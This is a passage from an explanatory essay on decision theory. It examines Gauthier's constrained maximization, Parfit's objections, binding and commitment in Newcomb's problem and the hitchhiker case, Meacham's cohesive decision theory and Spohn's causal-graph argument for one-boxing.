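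The game theorist Ken Binmore found it implausible that people can detect each other's dispositions this well. The experiments with strangers support him, since an accuracy of about 0.60 is too low to make constrained maximization worthwhile, even when everyone else is a constrained maximizer. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other. He suggested that the ability to promise sincerely might still bring benefits that outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken unnoticed. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if insincere promises work just as well. Peace of mind is one, but it seems too small a benefit to support the argument.

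### Who else is choosing a disposition?

The calculation assumes that r is fixed. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel considers what happens if other people's dispositions depend on the agent's own. If everyone she deals with would become a straightforward maximizer as soon as she became a constrained one, she would gain nothing from the change. Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers.

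If everyone is choosing, r depends on what people expect. Suppose p is four times q, so the disposition is advantageous only when more than a third of the population have it. Each person does best to become a constrained maximizer if everyone expects more than a third to do so, and to remain a straightforward maximizer if everyone expects fewer. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, and a group of rational people can't determine from the inequality alone which to hold. Mintoff thinks the argument can be repaired if each person works out what it would be rational for the others to choose, instead of starting with a fixed probability.

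The argument also has a gap when people are transparent. Two constrained maximizers who know each other's dispositions know that each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but it doesn't follow that either expects the other to cooperate. Mintoff compares them to two people who are each waiting for the other to move first.

One could try to fill this gap by redefining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates exactly when she believes the other person is a constrained maximizer. The philosopher Holly Smith rejected a very similar proposal as circular, because nobody could tell whether the other person met the definition without already knowing what a constrained maximizer was. Richmond Campbell, another philosopher, suggested looking for a separate property, such as being ready to return cooperation after seeing the first player cooperate. But someone with this property might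 still defect when both players move at once, because he fears exploitation. A constrained maximizer who followed Campbell's definition would cooperate with him while knowing that he was about to defect.

Gauthier also compares only two dispositions, constrained and straightforward maximization. Suppose some people cooperate with everyone. A constrained maximizer cooperates with them and gets 2, but an agent who cooperates with constrained maximizers and defects against these people gets 3 from them. So constrained maximization may not be the best disposition available, even where it beats straightforward maximization.

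Most of these difficulties disappear in Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker case. The predictor and the driver are stipulated to respond to the disposition they read, so only one person has a disposition to choose. That person benefits from being disposed to one-box or pay even if the predictor or driver reads dispositions only slightly better than chance. Gauthier's claim about dispositions is most secure in these cases, so they are good for testing whether acting on the disposition is rational too.

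### Parfit's rational irrationality

Parfit argued that it can be rational to make yourself disposed to act irrationally, and that the resulting acts are still irrational. In one of his examples, a man and a woman, both transparent, are alone on a desert island. The man keeps threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both, to make the woman his slave. She acquires a disposition to ignore threats whatever the consequences. Since he can see this, he has no reason to threaten her again. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to set off the bomb unless she gives him a coconut. If she acts on her disposition, they will both die.

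Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for her to refuse. He later revised his principle, and Parfit distinguishes three versions of it. The last column of this table shows how each version applies to the hitchhiker.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if the agent | Is it rational to refuse the coconut? | Is it rational to pay in town? |
|---|---|---|
| acquired it because she reasonably believed it would make her life go better | Yes | Yes |
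| has reason to believe that acquiring it did make her life go better | Only if it has already brought her a greater benefit, such as saving her life | Yes |
| has reason to believe that having it is making her life go better now | No | No |

The middle version looks like a reasonable compromise when the hitchhiker's disposition has saved her life and the threat-ignorer's is about to end hers, so Parfit changes the example. Suppose the threat-ignorer would already have died without her disposition, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If she hands over the coconut, she will soon be free. The middle version implies that she should refuse and die, because her disposition did her more good than the harm it is about to do. Parfit finds it hard to see why a past benefit should give her any reason to do this.

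The last version gives the right answer about the coconut, but no longer supports paying the driver. Once the hitchhiker is in town, she would be better off without her disposition, if only for as long as it takes to walk past the cash machine. Parfit concludes that Gauthier has shown at most that trustworthiness benefits people while they are negotiating agreements. He has not shown that it benefits them when the time comes to keep their word. (In 1994 Gauthier changed his principle again, treating threats differently from promises.)

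In another of Parfit's examples, adapted from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and soon leaves, but until then the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that these acts were useful because they helped to convince the robber. Parfit then supposed that the robber had watched the man take the drug and already knew its effects, so the acts did no good. On Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they result from a disposition that it was rational to acquire.

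Sobel draws a similar distinction between whether a preference is rational and whether it is rational to cultivate it. Someone who is sure that only people who don't want wealth ever get it has a reason to stop wanting it. His desire could still be rational, because he might go on wanting wealth however long he thought about what it is and what it makes possible. Sobel opposes the philosopher Duncan MacIntosh's view that the benefits of having a preference can make it rational.

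### Gauthier's defence of the act

In the original version of his argument, Gauthier started from the ordinary view that an act is rational if it is best for the agent. An agent would do better if she believed Gauthier's theory instead, so the ordinary view implied that she should believe it, and Gauthier concluded that his theory was true. Parfit reports a short reply suggested by Shelly Kagan. Gauthier's theory conflicts with the ordinary view, so it must be false if the ordinary view is true. If the ordinary view is false, it doesn't matter what that view implies she should believe.

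Gauthier later dropped the ordinary view as a premise, but he still relied on the benefits of accepting his theory. Those benefits can't show that the theory is true, and Gauthier conceded something close to this. He imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the beliefs could be false even though holding them was beneficial. In Parfit's version, the demon rewards the belief that people act rationally only if their name is Bertie and they are wearing a pink bow tie.

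Gauthier made a different argument in a debate about nuclear deterrence. He held that if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliation, it is also rational to retaliate when deterrence fails, because nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. David Lewis replied that it can be rational to form an intention that it would be irrational to carry out. Parfit adds that such policies don't really require the acts. The hitchhiker gets her lift because she is disposed to pay, and the payment is only an unwelcome side effect. If the payment caused her to get the lift, CDT would recommend it.

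Gauthier found Lewis's position hard to understand, since someone who knows that retaliation would be irrational seems unable to intend it. Mintoff, following the philosopher Gregory Kavka, thinks this claim is ambiguous. If it means that she can't form the intention and remain rational, Kavka can agree, because he thinks she becomes irrational by forming it. If it means that she can't form the intention at all, it is false, because she could expose herself to influences that would make her irrational in the way she needs to be to form it. Parfit allows that if her disposition is then too strong for her to resist, this might protect her from some kinds of criticism, but he denies that it would make her retaliation rational, so it doesn't help Gauthier either.

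In his most interesting reply, Gauthier argued that a fully rational agent assesses her policies first, then judges individual acts by the policies they belong to. Kavka granted that following plans has advantages, such as saving time and coordinating with others. But he thought that a rational person also reconsiders a plan when the stakes are high and she has learned that it can no longer do what she adopted it for.

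This reply to Gauthier works better for failed threats than for the hitchhiker. A country that has threatened retaliation learns something new when its enemy attacks anyway, but the hitchhiker's disposition has worked as she hoped, and she has learned nothing in town that she didn't expect in the desert. A defender of Gauthier can reasonably ask why she should reconsider. The causal decision theorist answers that she has already been rescued and refusing to pay won't undo that, so the success of her plan gives her no reason to pay.

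### Should success decide?

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Justin Fisher keeps Gauthier's general approach but replaces his formulation, which Fisher thinks has important problems. He thinks that intuitions give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He argues instead that people use the notion of rationality for certain purposes, and that his theory serves those purposes better.

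But people use the notion of rationality for more than one purpose. When they decide which habits to teach their children, or whom to trust as a business partner, they are assessing dispositions, and a theory like Fisher's suits them well. Someone with two boxes in front of her wants to know which act to choose, and she might still choose badly by following a theory that is excellent for deciding whom to trust.

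*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares testing a decision theory to testing a medicine. The results depend on what the experimenter varies. If she varies people's acts and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If she varies people's decision theories and lets the predictor respond, those with a one-boxing theory tend to get the million, while those with a two-boxing theory tend to get the thousand. Both experiments measure causal effects. Greene concludes that the disagreement over Newcomb's problem is about which experiment shows what is rational.

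He favours testing decision theories by their results. He thinks that among people with the same goals, ability, luck and accuracy of beliefs, those who tend to do best should count as the most rational. Unlike EDT, this test gives the same advice whether or not the agent can see into the boxes. It also gives a sensible answer in the smoking lesion case. Neither an agent's choice nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so a theory that advises against smoking deprives her of the pleasure without improving her health.

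Greene thinks Gauthier's theory is incomplete because it doesn't specify the time from which an agent should evaluate her plans. The best plan is to one-box if she evaluates them before the prediction, but to two-box if she evaluates them afterwards. Greene's experiment starts when the agent can still adopt a decision theory, so it includes all the effects of adopting one.

A causal decision theorist can accept all of these results and still doubt that they matter to someone who is already facing the boxes. One-boxers do better on average because they usually find more money in front of them, and nothing she does now can put her in their position. Greene's case for one-boxing also depends on when the prediction was made. He says that if the predictor made it before the agent was born, her decision theory can't have influenced it, and the experiment no longer tests her rationality. So two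 people could face identical boxes, with equally reliable predictors, and Greene's argument would give only one of them a reason to leave the $1,000, even though each would gain exactly $1,000 by taking it.

### Rewards for foolishness

If a disposition were rational whenever it paid, a powerful enough being could apparently make any foolish disposition rational by rewarding it. In Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post on an internet forum, a demon scans people's brains and tortures anyone who is more than minimally rational. Being irrational would pay in the demon's world, but it wouldn't make irrational people's choices any more reasonable. Chappell applies the same point to Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer may envy a one-boxer's disposition but not her choice. The two-boxer would like to have that disposition until the predictor has filled the box, and then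 take both boxes.

A commenter on the post replied that the demon punishes people for how they think, while Newcomb's predictor cares only about what they will do. Greene makes the same distinction and counts only rewards for what people do. A demon killing everyone who used CDT would no more count against CDT than somebody poisoning every patient who takes a flu treatment would count against the treatment. Greene also denies that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, because the predictor rewards anyone expected to one-box, whatever their reasons.

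This excludes Chappell's demon, but it doesn't exclude predictors who reward foolish acts. Suppose a predictor has paid a million dollars to each writer he expected to burn her manuscripts next week, even after seeing the money in her account. He doesn't care which decision theory she uses. A theory that recommends burning the manuscripts would make its users richer, so by Greene's test it would be rational for her to burn them, although the money is already hers. The case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, with the manuscripts in place of the $1,000. Someone who thinks it is rational to leave the $1,000 should therefore accept that it is rational to burn the manuscripts, provided they are worth much less than a million dollars to the writer. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to take both boxes.

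### What a causal decision theorist can accept

A causal decision theorist can accept Gauthier's claim that it is rational to acquire a cooperative disposition, provided the agent can still acquire it before others read her and doing so has the higher expected payoff. But the theorist has to reject his claim that it is then rational to act on that disposition. Once the hitchhiker is in town, she still does better by keeping the money, however she acquired her disposition. Parfit points out that Gauthier and the ordinary view agree about which dispositions people should try to acquire and disagree only about whether it is rational to act on them.

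An agent who can change her dispositions therefore can't always do what CDT recommends. If she becomes someone who pays, she will later give away $1,000 for nothing. If she doesn't, she fails now to do something that would probably save her life. Parfit advises her to do the best she can, which means acquiring the disposition and accepting that she will act irrationally in town.

It would be easier for her if she believed Gauthier's theory, because she could then just decide to keep her word. But it is hard to believe a theory merely because the belief would be useful, and she might need something like drugs or hypnosis. The change would also have to last. Greene (2013) argues in *Rationality and Success* that it isn't enough for the driver to know her present disposition, because dispositions can change and he needs to predict whether she will pay. If she can still reconsider in town, CDT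 will favour keeping the money. A driver who foresees this will leave her in the desert, however sincere she is when she promises.

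## When does binding yourself in advance solve the problem?

A hitchhiker who is free to change her mind in town will keep the money, so she might try to give up that freedom. Suppose she hands the driver her cash card and PIN before they set off, so that he can withdraw the fare himself. This binds her because it leaves her no choice to make in town, though she has to trust him to take only $1,000. CDT recommends handing over the card because doing so gets her out of the desert.

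### An extra option or a strong will

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two abilities that people may mean by "binding". An agent may have an extra option now that takes her straight to the outcome she would have reached by following some plan. Or she may have only the usual options but enough willpower to carry out whatever she plans.

Willpower can't help the hitchhiker if she always follows CDT. Paying in town violates CDT, so if she planned to pay and then did so, she would no longer be following it. While following CDT, she can carry out only plans whose every step it would recommend even without the plan. The extra option of binding herself in advance does help, because she takes it in the desert, where it is the act with the best expected effects.

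*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* argues that this limit exists because an agent directly controls only what she does now. She should therefore treat her future acts like another person's. She can predict them and sometimes influence them, but she can't perform them now by planning them.

A device like the cash card turns the agent's future self into what Schwarz calls an "automaton" (*Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*). Someone who has bound herself to one-box will take only the opaque box, but by then she isn't deciding anything. Schwarz can therefore hold that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, while accepting that a rational agent may end up one-boxing.

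The benefit of committing in advance may explain some of the appeal of one-boxing. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were following EDT, and many agreed that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. They argued that committing to one-boxing would make the million likely. This is a good argument for someone who can commit before the predictor acts, and CDT endorses it in that case.

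### Before the prediction or after it

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right nine times in ten, and reads people who have bound themselves as well as he reads everyone else. If an agent binds herself to one-box before he makes his prediction, she has a 0.9 chance of finding the million, which is worth 900,000. If she doesn't, she will take both boxes, and her expected payoff is

0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

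An agent who binds herself before the predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty gains $799,000, so she should be willing to pay almost that much for the binding device. Once the predictor has acted, the device can't affect what is in the opaque box. It only stops her from taking the $1,000 in the other box, so binding herself at that stage loses her $1,000.

The hitchhiker's case works the same way. If the driver predicts correctly nine times in ten, she raises her expected payoff from 100,000 to 899,100 by binding herself to pay before he decides whether to give her a ride. If she waits until they reach town to bind herself, she loses the fare and gains nothing.

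| Case, with a reader who is right nine times in ten | Binding before he reads her | Binding after he has acted |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem (binding to one-box) | Gains 799,000 | Loses 1,000 |
| Hitchhiker (binding to pay) | Gains 799,100 | Loses 1,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a reader (binding to cooperate) | Gains 0.6 | Loses 1 |

An agent may not know whether Newcomb's predictor has already made his prediction. Let t be her probability that he has not. Binding herself is then worth 799,000t − 1,000(1 − t), which is positive when t is above 1/800, so she should bind herself even if she is nearly sure that it is too late.

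If t is 0, no device helps. Meacham imagines a predictor who made his prediction before the agent was born. Even if she owned a perfect binding device, she would have no reason under CDT to use it, because nothing she ever does can influence what he put in the box. She takes both boxes and, if he is nearly infallible, probably gets $1,000. An agent who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her is also too late, unless she had already bound herself to one-box with any predictor she might meet. It is less clear whether that would be wise, since some predictors might reward two-boxers.

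Being able to settle several acts at once can even make a CDT agent worse off, if the prediction has already been made. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if a predictor who is almost never wrong expected the agent to one-box. After choosing, the agent has to bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

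If she makes the two choices separately, she knows that she will bet on the predictor, because he is nearly always right. She can then one-box and expect $125. Now suppose she can settle both acts together. If he expected her to one-box, she would get $175 by taking both boxes and betting against him. But as soon as she leans towards two-boxing, she has reason to think that he foresaw it, and a different combination looks better. She can't settle on any of them, and the essay puts the value of her indecision at $75. The power to settle her bet in advance has cost her $50. (This assumes the essay's preferred version of CDT, which picks the best choice when several are stable.)

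### Is it a fault to lack the power?

Many agents have no binding device, and CDT can lead them into trouble they can foresee. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne gave an extreme example in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004). Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within two minutes. The first piece is half the apple, the second is a quarter, and so on. Eve values the whole apple at 1 unit of utility and each piece in proportion to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave Eden and loses 10 units.

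Eve believes that taking one piece won't influence what she does about the others. Each piece therefore gives her a little more apple without changing whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so under CDT she should take it. She takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, although she could have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden by stopping after a hundred pieces. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares her position to having circular preferences, which philosophers usually regard as clearly irrational.

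Eve escapes if she can bind herself at the start to taking only the first hundred pieces. The binding would have to be perfect, because even a one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each later piece, independent of the others, would make her certain to lapse infinitely often.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve's misfortune is no objection to CDT. She is perfectly rational but lacks a useful power, the ability to bind herself. Meacham generalizes this as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. By this principle, the hitchhiker's death wouldn't count against CDT either, since she would have survived with a binding device.

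Meacham rejects the principle. He compares it to an older defence of CDT, which concerns the power to randomise. In Death in Damascus, Death will look for a certain man tomorrow in the city named in his appointment book. Death wrote the entry weeks ago, based on a reliable prediction. The man can go to Damascus or Aleppo. Whichever city he leans towards, he has reason to think Death will be there and that he should go to the other, so neither choice is stable under CDT. If he could toss a coin whose result Death couldn't foresee, he would have a 50 per cent chance of surviving.

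Meacham rejects the defence that the instability doesn't count against CDT because it troubles only people who can't randomise. He thinks the man with the coin faces a different and much easier problem. Being omniscient would help him too, but that doesn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who aren't. Meacham makes the same objection to telling Eve that she would have been fine with a binding device.

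Greene has a similar objection. The driver leaves the hitchhiker in the desert because he expects her to keep the money. With enough charm, she could persuade him to take her regardless of his prediction, but nobody would say that she dies for lack of charm.

Schwarz is more sympathetic to the defence. He has argued that ideally rational agents could randomise, and he leans towards thinking they could also bind themselves. If he is right, the defect is in Eve and not in CDT. This still leaves open what a decision theory should tell people who have the defect, as most of us do.

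Meacham does accept the weaker principle that it is unfair to blame a decision rule for a bad result if no rule could have avoided it without binding. This doesn't help CDT, because other rules would have kept Eve in Eden and saved the hitchhiker without binding. A causal decision theorist can reply, as she does to Gauthier, that a rule worth having may still recommend the worse act.

### Why ain'cha rich?

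The Binding Principle also weakens CDT defenders' answer to the taunt "why ain'cha rich?" The standard reply, from the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is that the predictor rewards people he expects to act irrationally, so irrational people do well. Meacham finds this reply consistent but unsatisfying. It won't persuade anyone who thinks one-boxing is rational.

A more ambitious reply is that followers of EDT also end up poor in some cases. Gibbard and Harper pointed to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where EDT, too, recommends taking both boxes, so its followers usually leave with $1,000.

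Frank Arntzenius later added a case in which only EDT does badly. The Yankees will play the Red Sox ten times, with a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she is going to win it. A CDT agent ignores the prediction because her bet has no effect on the game, so she backs the Yankees every time and expects to finish $7 ahead. An EDT agent reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1. She therefore backs the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 overall.

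An EDT agent who can bind herself avoids both losses. She commits to one-boxing before she sees into the boxes, and to backing the Yankees before the predictor tells her anything. By the Binding Principle, neither case then counts against EDT. But a CDT agent with the same power still takes both boxes when the predictor decided before she was born, and so ends up poor. Anyone who defends CDT with the Binding Principle therefore gives up the best reply to the question about riches, and Meacham thinks the question then favours EDT.

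So a causal decision theorist has to give something up. If she drops the principle, she can still say that EDT has embarrassing cases of its own, but she has to count Eve's expulsion against CDT. If she keeps it, she has to fall back on the standard reply. That reply is most convincing when the predictor decided before the agent was born, since a two-boxer who meets him never had any way of getting the million.

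### When the reward is for an intention

Binding works by settling what an agent will do, so it may fail when the reward depends on something else, such as what the agent intends. In Kavka's toxin puzzle (1983), a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will receive the money before the time comes to drink, and you are then free to change your mind. By then, drinking can only make you ill, so CDT recommends not drinking. If you can work this out tonight, it is hard to see how you can intend to drink.

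Kavka thought you could win the money by binding yourself to drink the toxin. As Greene reports, Edward McClennen replied that this would ensure you drink it but not that you intend to. You might just expect to drink it, as you might expect to sneeze. You need something that acts on your mind before midnight, such as a drug that gives you the intention. CDT would recommend taking the drug, then abandoning the intention as soon as midnight had passed.

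Greene concludes that the puzzle is no special problem for CDT, whose followers are as likely as anyone to choose the intention if they get the chance. But this seems hasty when no drug is available. Someone who reliably keeps her resolutions can intend to drink the toxin just by deciding to, because she expects to follow through tomorrow. A CDT agent can't form the intention this way, because she expects to pour the toxin away.

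If the offer changes so that the billionaire pays if he predicts at midnight that you will drink, an ordinary binding device works again, because making sure you drink influences his prediction. Greene thinks this version is much closer to real life, where people, like the hitchhiker's driver, mostly care about what someone will do.

### Keeping a resolution without a device

McClennen thought it could be rational for an agent to keep her resolutions. On the standard view of planning, an agent predicts what she will choose at each later stage, then picks the best course that she would actually follow. The hitchhiker predicts that she would keep the money once in town, so a plan to pay isn't available to her. McClennen's "resolute" chooser (*Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, 1990) picks the plan that is best from her current position and resolves to follow it. When the time comes, she acts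 on it because she resolved to. A resolute hitchhiker would therefore resolve in the desert to pay, and would do so once in town.

This is the willpower Meacham described, so she can't have it and also follow CDT in town. McClennen has to show that her resolution gives her a reason to pay even though paying leaves her worse off.

Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, argues that a decision alone can sometimes bind you. In his example, Ulysses is walking home to dinner and knows that he will pass a bar called the Sirens, where his friends will invite him in, and that by then he will prefer to join them. The philosopher Jon Elster would advise him to take another road, so that he can't enter the bar. Verbeek thinks it can be enough for Ulysses to decide now to go home. He could still enter the bar, but his decision would make entering irrational.

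Verbeek takes this idea from Michael Bratman's work on planning. People have limited time and make mistakes under pressure, so they settle some questions in advance. Plans would be useless if people reconsidered them whenever they felt like it. Ulysses therefore shouldn't reconsider his plan unless he learns something new.

The usual objection is that if deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could make a bad idea reasonable just by deciding on it. Verbeek accepts that decisions create reasons, and gives an example in which this looks harmless. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give it to Jane, but only because of what she decided.

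It isn't clear that any of this helps the hitchhiker. Ulysses has reason to stick to his plan because he distrusts the judgement he will make outside the bar. The hitchhiker has no such doubts, because she knows in the desert that keeping the money will leave her $1,000 better off, and that will still be true when she reaches town.

Verbeek describes an eleven-year-old boy, Mark, who dislikes girls but expects to like them when he is older. Mark has no reason to think his later judgement will be mistaken, so Verbeek thinks Mark shouldn't commit himself to avoiding girls. Fairness might give the hitchhiker a reason to pay the driver, but if she cares about being fair to him, CDT can already take that into account.

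### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

A resolution also has to come in time. Greene points out that in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, the agent hears about the predictor only when he offers her the boxes. She has never resolved to one-box, so McClennen's theory gives her the same advice as CDT. McClennen suggested in a footnote that one might ask what she would have resolved to do if she had thought about it earlier, but he didn't develop the idea.

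Meacham works out a rule of this kind, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do at the start, whether or not she had any way of binding herself. Let CS be a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem she could face. Its cohesive expected utility is

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) · iu(w).

Here each w is a way the world might be, and iu(w) is the value she initially placed on it. The term ic(w : CS) is her initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that she follows the strategy. In the causal version of the theory, this supposition concerns what would happen if she followed the strategy. In the evidential version, the term is an ordinary conditional probability. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act it assigns to her present situation.

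If a hitchhiker's driver is right nine times in ten, a strategy that includes paying is worth 899,100 when evaluated from the starting point, and one that includes keeping the money is worth 100,000. Under cohesive decision theory, she should therefore pay when she is in town, even if she never planned or promised to.

One objection is that an agent should act on what she believes now, not on what she believed at the start. Meacham replies that she does use what she has learned, because her strategy can assign different acts depending on what she knows. If the objection is that the act doesn't maximize expected utility by her present beliefs, he thinks it assumes that the standard theory is right. He doesn't claim that his own theory is correct, and he admits that it has odd results. Suppose an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of a bar. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so on his theory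 she should go, even if she expects that she will drink once there.

The theory also depends on what counts as the agent's initial beliefs. Meacham favours the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. Greene objects that an agent without evidence wouldn't know whether the driver had already made his prediction. If the driver is nearly infallible and the fare is $1,000, the strategy of paying is best only if she thinks there is more than a 0.001 chance that the prediction is still to come. If the fare is $500,000, the chance has to be more than 0.5. Greene thinks a good theory shouldn't make the agent's decision depend on that probability.

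His alternative, inceptive maximization, is to judge every plan from the beginning of everything, before anyone has predicted anything. He considers starting at the agent's birth but finds that arbitrary, since a predictor might have acted a moment earlier. Inceptive maximization gives the agent a reason to one-box even if the predictor decided before she was born. But it also requires her to evaluate a plan as though she could have adopted it before she existed, and a causal decision theorist can fairly object that she had no influence on anything then.

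A recent proposal is to treat such rules as theories of commitment rather than theories of rational choice. Decision theory would still determine which choices are rational, while commitment theory would cover when people should make their future selves choose irrationally. On this view, everyone should make one general commitment as early as possible, which is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The proposal is meant to give the same practical advice as FDT without calling the resulting acts rational.

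A causal decision theorist can accept much of this, because it agrees with Parfit that paying in town is irrational. But the commitment has to work like handing over the cash card, not like a resolution the hitchhiker can reconsider in town. Whether people can commit themselves this firmly just by thinking about it is a question for psychology. Under CDT, someone who first hears of the idea while looking at Newcomb's boxes should take both boxes, but she then has a reason to commit herself for the future.

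## Can CDT recommend cooperation if your disposition is treated as a cause?

A few writers think CDT recommends two-boxing only because the usual causal model of Newcomb's problem is incomplete. The model includes the agent's act, the prediction and the money, but leaves out the state of mind that leads her to act. If the predictor reads that state of mind, then her state of mind is one of the causes of the prediction, and perhaps a causal decision theorist should take this effect into account.

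### The missing cause

The standard graph of Newcomb's problem has three nodes:

```
act → money ← prediction
```

No arrow connects the act and the prediction, so the graph can't explain why the predictor is usually right. The enlarged graph adds a common cause of both:

```
            ┌→ prediction ─┐
decision ───┤              ├→ money
            └→ act ────────┘
```

The new node stands for a disposition, an intention or the agent's decision theory, depending on the author. All the arrows run forward in time. If an agent could set the node, CDT would recommend setting it to one-boxing. The dispute is about whether someone who is already looking at the boxes can still set it.

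### A two-boxer changes his mind

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that CDT can recommend cooperation, and that causal decision theorists should therefore one-box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976 and accepted the standard reply to "why ain'cha rich?", that the predictor rewards irrationality, but he came to find that reply "self-pitying" and wrong.

He starts with the toxin puzzle, in a version where a brain-reading device checks your intention at midnight and the prize is $10,000. If you don't decide until noon tomorrow, you should refuse to drink and avoid the illness, as before. If you decide tonight, your decision causes both the reading and the drinking. The money outweighs a few hours of illness, so you should decide to drink, and at noon you carry out that decision.

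This only works if the decision is firm. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so someone who expects to decide again tomorrow hasn't decided yet.

In 1982, the philosopher Ellery Eells had already added the agent's decision to the graph of Newcomb's problem. In his graph, an unknown factor influences both the prediction and the decision, and the decision causes the act. Eells argued that because an agent knows what she has decided, her act gives her no further evidence about the unknown factor or the prediction, so she should two-box. Spohn removes the unknown factor and lets the decision cause the prediction.

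He illustrates the change with three stories about smoking:

| What causes cancer | Should you smoke if you would enjoy it? |
|---|---|
| Smoking | No |
| A gene that also causes the desire to smoke | Yes, because abstaining would not help |
| The desire to smoke, by some route other than smoking | No, because a rational person would not have the desire |

He thinks Newcomb's problem is like the last story. His advice about the gene is the usual causal advice, so he still counts himself a causal decision theorist. He gives weight to a correlation between an act and something the act doesn't cause only when the agent's decision causes both.

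### An arrow that runs backwards

The enlarged graph shows which decision would be best, but CDT evaluates acts. Spohn therefore removes the decision node using a two-step formal procedure.

First, he deletes the node and draws an arrow between the act and the prediction to preserve their correlation. Such an arrow would normally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. Second, he deletes every arrow into the act, because an agent who is choosing treats her act as up to her. If the new arrow ran in the normal direction, this second step would delete it, leaving the standard graph, on which she should two-box.

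He therefore changes the first step, so that the arrow always starts at the act, even if it then runs backwards in time:

```
act → prediction → money
act → money
```

This arrow stays in place after the second step, so one-boxing now has the higher expected payoff ($990,000 against $11,000 if the predictor is right 99 times in 100). Spohn calls the reversed arrow a "shadow arrow", a trace of the common cause he has removed, and doesn't believe that acts can influence the past. He reverses it because he thinks timing shouldn't matter. If the predictor had read the decision after the act, the arrow would have pointed forwards in time and stayed in place, even though the decision would still have caused both events in the same way.

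A causal decision theorist can agree that timing shouldn't matter and conclude that both arrows should be removed. CDT also ignores a correlation between an act and a later event if the act doesn't cause that event.

### Is the decision still open?

The main objection is that the predictor has already read the agent's state of mind by the time she faces the boxes. Knowing which state would have been best when he read her doesn't settle what she should do now. The same problem arises in the last smoking story. If you already have the desire and it has done its damage, smoking will do you no further harm, so you might as well enjoy it.

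Spohn replies that an agent who starts deliberating only when she sees the boxes may already have been committed to one-boxing all along, just by being rational, and discover this when she thinks about it. People have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have commitments like this too. The predictor could have noticed her consistent rationality and filled the box because of it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but says the toxin puzzle doesn't have this weakness, because there you know about the offer before midnight.

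But if she discovers a commitment, she isn't choosing whether to have it. She could equally discover that she has always been committed to two-boxing, and then nothing she decides will put the million in the box. The reply also assumes that rationality favours one-boxing, which two-boxers deny.

Spohn's theory does better with the hitchhiker, who knows about the fare while she is still in the desert. Her decision there can cause both the driver's reading of her and her later payment, so she should decide to pay. But the decision may not last. Spohn discusses a woman who sincerely promises to marry a man and changes her mind two weeks later. An observer can say that she decided twice, but Spohn's graphs represent only the agent's own view, and she can't regard herself as decided while expecting to decide again. The driver is an observer, and he needs to know whether the hitchhiker will decide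 again in town.

This may also no longer count as CDT, since it looks more like FDT's intervention on the decision rule. But MacDermott and colleagues note that a version of CDT that ignored what the agent had observed would one-box even when the boxes are transparent, using only ordinary physical causes. So the disagreement is partly about what to call the theory and partly about whether an agent who can already see the money should choose as if she couldn't.

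### Cooperation as an equilibrium

Spohn also used the idea of a common cause to defend cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing only her own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in the dilemma is mutual defection. Spohn and Radzvilas, in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems*, point out that Nash equilibrium assumes the players' choices are causally independent, and that each player therefore treats her own choice as no evidence about the other's.

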